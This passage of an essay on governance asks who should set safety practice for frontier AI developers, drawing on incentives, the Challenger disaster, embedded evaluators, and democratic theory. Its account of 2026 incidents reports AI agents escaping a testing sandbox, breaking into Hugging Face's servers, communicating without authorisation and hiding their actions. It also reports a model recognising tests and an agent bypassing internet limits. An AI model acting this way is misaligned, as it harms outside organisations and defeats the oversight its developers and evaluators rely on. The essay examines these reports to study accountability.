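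Amodei (2023) told the US Senate that the best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that good practice spreads through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a rule such as demand C could spread through the industry without any legislator having to understand it. But his evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and the mechanism only works for practices that recruits have heard of and care about.

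Finally, developers pay for their failures. Victims can sue them, and customers can leave. This is a real incentive, but it has two gaps. Reputation punishes only the faults that outsiders hear about, so it can't replace outsiders who are able to find them. And a company usually bears only part of the harm it does. Let *G* be what the developer gains by releasing a model now instead of in three months, *p* the probability that the early release causes an accident, *H* the damage the accident would do, and *s* the share of the damage that the developer expects to bear. A developer that cares only about money will release early whenever

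$$G > s\,p\,H$$

Suppose the early release is worth \$1 billion to the company and carries a 1 per cent chance of \$500 billion in damage. The expected damage is \$5 billion. If the company expects to bear a tenth of that, its expected cost is \$0.5 billion and it comes out ahead. Everyone together is \$4 billion worse off on average, unless customers gain at least that much from having the model early. The company can therefore know all the facts, calculate correctly and still make the wrong decision for everyone else. These figures are invented, but *s*, the share of the damage the company expects to bear, is likely to be well below 1 for the worst accidents, because no company can pay out more than it owns.

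Amodei doesn't defend pure self-regulation either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that liability needs regulation alongside it.

### Olah's argument from incentives

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican audience in May 2026 that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives and constraints that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitics, and the "older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believed that many of his colleagues sincerely meant to do right, but that the incentives would influence them anyway. He concluded that it was enormously important to have people outside those incentives who pay close attention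 and are willing to say hard things.

This conclusion gives outsiders a reason to watch and criticise, but it doesn't establish who should make the decisions. It is consistent with leaving them all to the companies, as long as someone is watching.

Olah's argument about commercial pressure does not depend on his sincerity, which readers may doubt. Anthropic was then in talks to raise \$30 billion at a \$900 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*, and some critics regard a company's consultations with clergy as public relations. If Anthropic did send him to Rome to improve its image, that would be another example of commercial pressure shaping what a laboratory does. Amodei has made similar admissions about himself. When an interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered,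 "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune.

Competition is the easiest of these pressures to trace. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that while one company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. The companies might all prefer that everybody slow down, but none would want to go first. She points out that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its own rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The companies could agree on a common pace, but competition law makes agreements between rivals risky. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* for laboratories worried about this risk.

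Anthropic's plans give a rough measure of how much competition limits voluntary safety practice. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. These positions are consistent, because waiting would set Anthropic back against its competitors unless they had to wait too. But if safety requires roughly 60 days, Anthropic is prepared to do only about a quarter of that on its own, even though it publicly supports the longer wait and seems to mean it.

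Promises made in advance don't solve the problem, because the company can withdraw them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It had already softened a 2023 promise to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level before any of its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that it had released a third-level model without fully defining those safeguards. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

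Some revision is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. Dropping the pledge in February also didn't mean that Anthropic would never hold back. It delayed pretraining in November, even though Amodei said that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But without the pledge, outsiders can no longer count on Anthropic to hold back.

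### Getting used to a fault

A developer in the race sees the danger and goes ahead anyway. Pressure can also work more slowly, by changing what people regard as dangerous. The classic study of this slower effect is about a government agency with no commercial rival.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven of its crew. A rubber ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, showed that engineers had known about damage to these rings since 1981, when hot gas eroded one on the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no erosion, but the engineers investigated, calculated how much a ring could survive, noted that a second ring sat behind the first, and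 judged the risk acceptable. The erosion happened again on later flights. Each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis, and when the damage got worse they extended the analysis to cover it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly, but that meant going against a long series of decisions that they and their colleagues had signed, and their managers overruled them.

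Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, people mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable to those who had made the one before it. She rejected the popular story that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. She thought schedules and budgets mattered mainly by shaping what everybody considered normal. This closely fits Olah's point about sincerity, because nobody at NASA had to be greedy or dishonest for it to happen.

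One disaster supports only limited conclusions. Engineers accept small departures from a design all the time, and they are usually right to. Vaughan picked her case because it ended badly, so it can't show how often tolerated faults are harmless. It is also poor support for the idea that any overseer is better than none, because NASA had overseers. In a 1990 article, *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control*, Vaughan argued that NASA's internal safety staff depended too much on the organisation they were checking, while its outside advisory panel was too far removed to discover the problem.

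There are hints of the same process at AI companies. One is that Anthropic repeated its grading accident. Rodriguez describes a more worrying case, in which researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the tests hard to interpret. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If developers come to treat inconclusive safety tests as normal, that will be normalised deviance in Vaughan's sense. A single release can't establish this, though. Someone would have to compare the company's decisions across successive models to see whether its standard had slipped, and very few people outside the company can do that.

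### What developers caught in 2026, and what they missed

The most serious incident of the year happened in July. OpenAI agents escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the agents also communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

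The victim of the attack, Hugging Face, noticed it before the developer, OpenAI, did. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and in late August METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents were involved. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the inquiry, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident.

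Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for coming forward, but it did so at least three months after the first of those tests, and ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It is hard to know whether the public would have heard about Anthropic's breaches if there had been no similar incidents that summer.

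However, insiders have caught many problems. OpenAI's staff found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within what users had permitted, and the company dropped the release. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause other training of its most capable models. The company had already held up its largest training run for several weeks in August to tighten security.

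These pauses were expensive, so they count against the argument from incentives if it claims that companies never give up money for safety. They don't count much against Olah's version, which says only that incentives have an influence. OpenAI also made these decisions after a very public break-in, with legislators watching, so it is hard to tell whether the company had suddenly become more careful or was afraid of Congress.

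In these few cases, developers were better at catching faults that stayed inside the company than faults that had already got out. That might be a real pattern, since companies mainly monitor what happens internally, but the sample is tiny and skewed. It leaves out faults that a company found, tolerated and never mentioned, which are the ones most relevant to Vaughan's argument.

### The employees' letter

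On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone.

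The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, so that the option exists if somebody decides to use it. A person could sign without thinking that AI should be slowed down now. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request by describing the letter as urging the government to slow AI down.

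Very little has come of the letter. The United States has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but neither can be used to set the pace of research. More people did sign the letter. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes one signatory, Jasmine Wang, who put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier laboratories.

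The letter matters to the question of who should set safety practice mostly because of who wrote it. Pachocki has trained models, so nobody can dismiss his view for lack of that experience. Yet the letter he signed is a moral appeal, with a factual premise about automated research and a claim about what governments owe the public. People who know all the technical facts still have to make moral arguments to one another, because the facts don't settle how much risk is acceptable.

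The facts don't produce agreement either. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of a takeover by AI is overblown and that the biggest danger is a few companies capturing control of the technology. Inside the companies, according to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei thinks that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable. (Most staff at these companies haven't signed the letter, but not signing something is weak evidence of what a person thinks.)

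Leaving safety practice to the developers means leaving it to a few executives, because they make the decisions at an AI company, even when its thousands of employees disagree. The argument for self-government appeals to developers' knowledge, but an engineer who has all of that knowledge and thinks the next training run is reckless may have no more say over the run than an outsider.

An inside critic also has more to lose. In early October OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang's warning that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three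 safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if it had excellent grounds, an inside critic depends on the company for her salary and her access to the evidence, and loses both if it fires her.

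### Evaluators inside the building

Critics of an AI company have either inside access or independence, but not both. Amodei's proposal of 12 September was meant to combine them. Each frontier company would give a team from another organisation lasting access, much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

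Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested a model just before its release, and that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Occasional assessments can also miss problems that arise after them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the assessment covered a single month, and the incident happened four months later.

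Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI since then. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval before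 they publish.

METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, under agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November, and look for misbehaviour that internal tests and monitors may have missed. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but it hasn't. Under the terms Zvi quotes, however, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. Zvi thinks the commitment has partly slipped at both companies because employee-level access is expensive and awkward for a business with secrets to protect.

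Outside review appears to have changed at least one document. After METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, it said it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. That is useful, but evaluators can't yet do more than describe a problem, and the company decides what to do about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on real decisions.

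### Can a company capture its critics?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) predicts that embedded evaluators will gradually come to serve the company. Karpf imagines an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic who has the same skills as the staff, studies the same data, earns a fifth of the pay, and sooner or later applies for a job there. If evaluators are instead paid like the staff, he expects the money to come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and failed to stop its fraud. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf answers that they are there because the government requires it.

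Evaluators can lose their independence without taking a bribe. An evaluator who may later want a job, or just another invitation, has a reason to phrase a finding gently, and after a year in the building she may have adopted the staff's idea of what is normal, which is the problem Vaughan described. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company addresses only the crudest conflict of interest. The companies also choose their own reviewers. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new evaluators, for more than \$5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, to its credit, but the prospect of such an offer could compromise an auditor's independence.

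A captured evaluator could be worse than none, because the public would relax. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project who fear that companies under Amodei's plan would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Outsiders can check for signs of this. Karpf's prediction will look weaker if METR publishes something that embarrasses Anthropic and still keeps its access, but he was probably right if METR's reports get milder each year while the models get more dangerous.

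### Outsiders have incentives too

A developer could fairly object that incentives bias everyone. Newspapers gain readers from alarming stories, and safety nonprofits raise money from worried people. Apollo Research argued in September that safety requires embedded evaluators, and by November it had become one. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI had made safety legislation more likely, so a legislator who demands a ban may be trying to win votes as well as prevent a catastrophe.

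Companies are also outsiders to one another, and they prescribe rules for their rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and start-ups can't. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei had earlier been accused of wanting regulation only Anthropic could easily comply with, and that Anthropic called this account of his views "complete and utter nonsense". Charlie Bullock of LawAI suspects nearly the opposite. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of what the essay recommends, and that Anthropic lobbies like a company that wants as little oversight as possible. Sacks and Bullock can't both be right about Anthropic's aims, but they agree that people should judge its proposals without relying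 on its good intentions.

Outsiders do have incentives of their own, so a critic doesn't deserve trust simply because she works elsewhere. But this doesn't mean developers should be left to set safety practice themselves. Olah's argument requires only that outsiders not share the developers' incentives, even if they have others. A nonprofit that depends on public worry for its funding will tend to exaggerate a fault in a sandbox, while a company that has already scheduled the test will tend to play it down. If both say the sandbox is sound, we have better evidence than either could give alone. If they disagree, at least one of them has a motive to publish the disagreement.

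An outsider who exaggerates a fault may cause a needless delay, and Amodei considers even six weeks very substantial in this race. A developer who plays down a fault may harm people who never agreed to the test. The outsider still shouldn't always win, because enough needless delays would add up to a great deal of lost medicine and science. But the risk of such harm is a reason to make sure that some of the people checking a sandbox have nothing to gain from finding it sound. The company can't pick and pay those checkers. A government could, though it would have interests of its own.

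## Does being put at risk give people a say?

A developer may invite outside checkers in just because it finds them useful. Many outsiders think they are owed a say even without an invitation, because the developer's work could harm them. The developer may answer that they are interfering in something that isn't their concern.

Suppose a chemical plant opens next to a woman's house. She knows no chemistry, but she objects to the smell. The manager tells her that she doesn't understand the process and that the plant is none of her business. He is right about the process, but if a tank bursts, the gas will reach her bedroom whether or not she understands chemistry, so the plant is partly her business. It is less clear what she may demand. She might ask for an explanation, a safeguard, a veto, or the right to choose the plant's methods.

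A demand for an explanation is the easiest to defend. Explaining takes the manager little effort, and without an explanation a neighbor can't decide whether to move or what to do when the alarm sounds. After gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress passed a law that makes companies disclose the hazardous chemicals they store, and people don't have to prove they know any chemistry to see the list.

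She can also demand a safeguard that reduces the danger to a level she can reasonably be asked to bear. Her claim is stronger the greater the danger and the cheaper the safeguard. The manager can still choose between a thicker tank and a smaller stock of gas.

A veto is much harder to justify. If each of 5,000 neighbours had one, any of them could close the plant or demand a fortune for her consent. It would be strange to offer only a leaflet to a neighbour who faced a one in ten chance of being killed by the plant every year, but she could have it shut without a personal veto, because a risk that large would be wrong to impose on anybody.

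Her claim to choose the method is the weakest, because being in danger gives her a strong interest in the result but not the knowledge to achieve it. If she insists on a valve she has read about, she may make a burst more likely.

Demands A and B are for safeguards: proof before release that a model stays within its permission, and an outside check of containment before a risky test. Being at risk is enough reason to make either demand. Demand C, which would keep graders away from a model's written reasoning, is a choice of method, so anyone who makes it needs the technical reasons as well.

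### Who counts as affected?

The plant puts a few thousand neighbours at risk, but a model that can break into computers could harm people anywhere there is an internet connection. The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its best-known defence, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007), starts from the problem that a democracy can't vote on who belongs to it until somebody has settled who may take part in that vote. The principle offers a way to settle this without a prior vote.

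Under this principle, we can't tell who should take part in a decision until somebody has made it. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a model's ability to hack. The decision affects a company like Hugging Face if the developer runs the test and the model escapes, but not if the developer cancels the test. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepts that this gives nearly everybody a say in nearly every decision.

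A developer could fairly call this absurd, since eight billion people can't vote on a test. One way to soften it is to give people with more at stake a bigger say. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, contrasts this view with the view that everyone affected should have an equal chance to take part, and thinks it fits better with democracy as a way of adding up interests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend the weighted version. If *s* is how much a decision affects a person, her share of the vote is

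$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Suppose each of a laboratory's 5,000 employees has 100 units at stake in a decision, and each of the 300 million strangers it puts at risk has a hundredth of a unit at stake. With equal votes, the staff would have fewer than 2 votes in every 100,000. With votes weighted by stake, they would have a seventh of the total, and the strangers would still win. In practice, nobody can measure the stakes, and everybody would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

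Robert Nozick had a more basic objection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, but none of them gets a vote, because the choice is hers. A developer could argue that decisions about its own model are likewise its to make, even when they affect other people.

I think the cases differ in what the affected people stand to lose. A rejected suitor loses something he never had a claim to, while the plant's neighbour may suffer lung damage. A more defensible principle would therefore give people a say only when a decision might harm their bodies, their property, or something else they have a claim to. It would exclude a rival company that loses customers to a better model, but include a company whose servers the model breaks into. This principle is narrower than Goodin's, though for the worst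 accidents it could still give most of the world a say.

Other philosophers start from different principles. On the *all-subjected principle*, people should have a say in a decision if it binds them, as a law binds citizens. An AI company can't fine or imprison anyone, so its decision to release a model binds no member of the public. On this view, the neighbour can vote on the laws about chemical plants but not on the plant itself, which is roughly how democracies already work. The principle has its own unresolved problem, because states also bind foreigners who had no part in making the law. On a third view, people have a say because they are members of a political community. If a failed test in California shut down a hospital in Kenya, the patients might on this view deserve compensation, but they would have had no claim to take part in the decision.

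Neither rival works well for harm that crosses borders, and the all-affected principle makes it hard to decide anything at all. It seems more useful as a reason to inform people and answer their objections than as a rule for deciding who gets a vote.

### Risk without consent

A person can have a claim against being endangered without having a claim to vote. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, but that other considerations can override this right.

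People who are put at risk often can't be given a say, because ordinary life constantly imposes risks on others. Someone driving to the shop might kill a cyclist, and someone visiting a friend might pass on the flu. If these acts needed the consent of everyone they endangered, nobody could drive or visit friends. A developer can ask why training a model should need such consent.

Hansson doesn't think it is enough that the total benefits of a risk exceed its total costs, since one person might then carry all the danger while others take all the benefit. He proposes instead that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving more or less passes this test. Each driver endangers the others, and in return all of them get to travel. (It passes less easily for people who never drive.)

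The fact that life is full of risks doesn't settle whether this one is acceptable. AI might pass Hansson's test, because someone a model endangers today may live longer thanks to a drug that a model helps to find. But the exchange is unequal, because a handful of companies can expose strangers to this kind of danger and the strangers get no comparable freedom. The companies also judge for themselves whether the exchange benefits those strangers.

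The size of the risk to each person can be misleading here. Suppose a training run gave every person alive a one in a million chance of dying from it. For each person that is about as dangerous as driving a couple of hundred miles, and few people would cancel a trip over it. But across the whole population the expected number of deaths is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000$$

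Each of the eight billion people at risk has only a weak complaint of her own, but 8,000 expected deaths are plainly too many for a company to accept on its own authority. Individual consent can't solve this, because nobody can ask eight billion people and a single refusal would stop development. Somebody has to decide for them. Elected governments claim the right to do so, but that claim needs its own defence.

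### The case against "democratizing AI"

Some writers want the public to take part much more directly. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, describes their view as a call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment, and gives five objections to it.

The first objection is that the call for a public say rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't meet a real need to justify power. People who rule others have to justify their power, and voting is one way for the ruled to make them do so. But a company that designs a model doesn't usually rule anybody, so it doesn't need the public's authorisation as a parliament does. This is a good reply to people who would treat all software as if it were law. It works less well against the plant's neighbour, because she complains of danger and has never claimed that the manager governs her.

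Himmelreich's second objection is that wider participation is redundant because legislatures, agencies and courts already exist. That depends on whether those institutions have power over the decision. The White House accord of September 2026 was voluntary, so an American who wanted demand B enforced couldn't simply rely on the existing system. But she could ask her representatives to change that, which is closer to Himmelreich's approach than a public vote on each test would be.

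Third, participation takes a lot of time and money, which creates new injustices because people with spare evenings and a good education will dominate the meetings. Supporters of participation acknowledge this. *How to build the AI-enabled society*, a proposal from the British research project Public Voices in AI (2024–2025), says that people with the social capital to help shape AI take part and others don't. The project tried to correct this by funding work led by groups such as the Migrants' Rights Network. Organisers can also pay people to attend and choose them by lot. These measures make participation fairer but also more expensive, so they only partly answer the objection.

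The fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted. A panel that spends a weekend on one system may overlook people who are not in the room, or better uses of the same money. This can happen, but engineers overlook things too. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, recommend involving people who have experienced a system's effects in designing evaluations, collecting data and interpreting results. A nurse who works with a hospital's scheduling model may know which of its mistakes nobody records, though she would probably add less to a test of a sandbox.

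Finally, Himmelreich thinks that participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. Someone who is unfairly refused a loan because of a model needs the loan and a court that will enforce her rights, and taking part in a workshop wouldn't give her either. The reply is that injustices are hard to correct before anyone has noticed them, and the people who suffer them usually notice first. Both points seem right to me, and they support listening to complaints more than sharing control.

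Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight initially plausible arguments against democratizing AI are misconceived. They also point out that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. This matters for judging Himmelreich, who would make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic instead of inviting the public into more of the decisions. His objections therefore count against a referendum on a training run, but hardly at all against an accountable inspectorate that checks sandboxes.

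Lay panels on AI have asked for less than he fears. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*, five members of a panel that advised Public Voices in AI, including a retired librarian, a full-time carer and a consultant wargamer, call themselves "experts in our own lives". They want the government to teach people about AI, and they want engineers to think through the consequences of design decisions with the people those decisions will affect, but they don't ask for a veto. The panel's influence was also modest. Its members guided the project's research, helped with a cartoon strip about AI and advised on guidance for developers. Some had already sat on earlier AI panels, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours.

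*Going public* (Groves 2023) reports that major AI companies increasingly call for public participation and that some have hired staff to organise it. A panel that a company convenes can advise it, but the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers.

### Who may blame a developer?

The complaint about meddling fits blame better than it fits a request for a safeguard, because only blame depends on the speaker's standing.

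The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed two ways to lose the standing to condemn others in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay on who may condemn terrorists. A government may have done something just as bad, which invites the retort "Look who's talking". Or it may have helped to bring about the act it condemns, and then the accused can answer that the government is involved in it too. Cohen thought that these retorts disqualify the government from condemning the act but don't show that the act was justified.

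In *On Minding Your Own Business* (2011), Linda Radzik added the problem of meddling. She was arguing against Stephen Darwall's theory of accountability, which she thought implied that everyone may sanction every wrongdoer for every misdeed. That seems too permissive. If a man breaks a promise to his sister, she may reproach him for it, but a stranger on the bus may not.

On this view, whether an outsider is meddling depends on which wrong she is criticizing. If an AI company cheats two of its engineers out of a bonus, a bishop on another continent may have little standing to criticize it. But if the company tests a model's hacking skills in a sandbox it could escape, the wrong concerns everyone whose computer the model might reach. So the charge of meddling is weakest for the practices outsiders complain about most, such as containment and release.

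Hypocrisy is a more awkward charge, because many critics use the products. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and found that more than half used general chatbots, while 83 per cent thought AI's present effect on society was negative. At least a third must therefore have been in both groups. They were hypocrites only if they broke a rule they wanted others to keep. A columnist who checks her spelling with ChatGPT is a hypocrite if she writes that nobody should ever use it, but not if she complains that OpenAI released a model without showing that it stays within its permission.

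She may still be slightly complicit, since her subscription helps pay for the next training run. But her contribution is tiny, and her employer may require her to use the product. If subscribing disqualified people from criticizing a developer, developers could escape most criticism by becoming popular.

Governments that buy AI for war are in a worse position to blame developers. By July 2025, the US Department of Defense had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to \$200 million each. If a defence ministry presses a developer to deliver a system for choosing targets by a fixed date, and an official later blames the developer for skipping tests, the developer can answer that the ministry set the deadline. Buying AI doesn't by itself make a government complicit, because it could also pay for more testing and wait for the results. And this reply affects only the government's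 standing to blame the developer. A parliament may still have the right to pass a law about testing, even if the government is partly to blame.

Macalester Bell doubts that these conditions on blame should exist at all. In *The Standing to Blame* (2013), she argues that a hypocrite deserves criticism for her hypocrisy, but that this doesn't make it wrong for her to voice the blame. By blaming someone, a person can protest against a wrong, tell bystanders what the standard is, and push the wrongdoer to change, even if she is no better than her target. Complicit people sometimes make very useful critics. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US military. Google paid their salaries, but they also knew the company far better than uninvolved outsiders did.

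One objection to Bell is that a hypocrite holds other people to rules but exempts herself, and her target can reasonably resent that. Bell's view still seems to me better for safety practice, where the people listening mostly need to learn about the fault. But even if Cohen is right, a developer gains little. On his view, the developer may refuse to be lectured by a particular government, but the charge may still be true, so the developer still owes an answer to everyone else at risk.

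### What researchers and the public want

None of the large surveys comparing AI researchers with the public includes a question about whether people at risk may set conditions on a hacking test. The closest evidence is about how each group views AI's risks and public involvement in general.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. In June and July 2024, 5,318 people, about 5.3 per cent of those invited, completed the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 of the responses. The stated response rate of 7.6 per cent includes people who started but did not finish. The team then compared some of the answers with two surveys of the UK public from 2023.

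Loakman and Lin's survey is much smaller. They recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where users fill in one another's surveys. They removed self-described practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, which left 76 practitioners, meaning academics and people in industry, to compare with the 212 members of the public.

| Opinion | Researchers or practitioners | Public | Survey |
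|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI's present effect on society is negative | 46% | 83% | Loakman and Lin |
| AI's future effect on society will be negative | 51% | 77% | Loakman and Lin |

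Both surveys find the public gloomier than the experts, but Loakman and Lin's practitioners are far gloomier than the UCL researchers, so we should be careful with all the numbers. The UCL researchers came from 92 countries and the public they were compared with came from one, though researchers working in Britain didn't differ much from the rest. Over three quarters of the UCL sample worked in universities or research organisations, so most were outsiders to the companies that train the largest models. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out that the researchers also answered before reasoning models arrived. The members of the public in Loakman and Lin's survey were mostly European and fairly young, and 30 per cent worked in technology.

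Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Loakman and Lin found that 31 per cent of practitioners, but only 4 per cent of the public, would let companies train on public data without explicit consent. In the UCL survey, 47 per cent of academic researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, compared with 37 per cent of the UK public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", and among people who gave an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

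*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, concludes that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". They would rather hear from people about the uses of AI than about what to research and build. The report also finds that researchers tend towards a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes people's worries to ignorance. Its summary gives no percentages for either finding, so it doesn't show how many researchers hold these views, or whether most do.

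A survey team asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI and got 3,718 answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorts most of them and lists a lack of public participation in 0.1 per cent, or about four people. About 200 named the public's poor understanding of AI. Other researchers may want the public involved without making it their greatest worry. Two thirds of the sample agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world. Many researchers may want developers to answer to the public for the results without giving it a say in the research.

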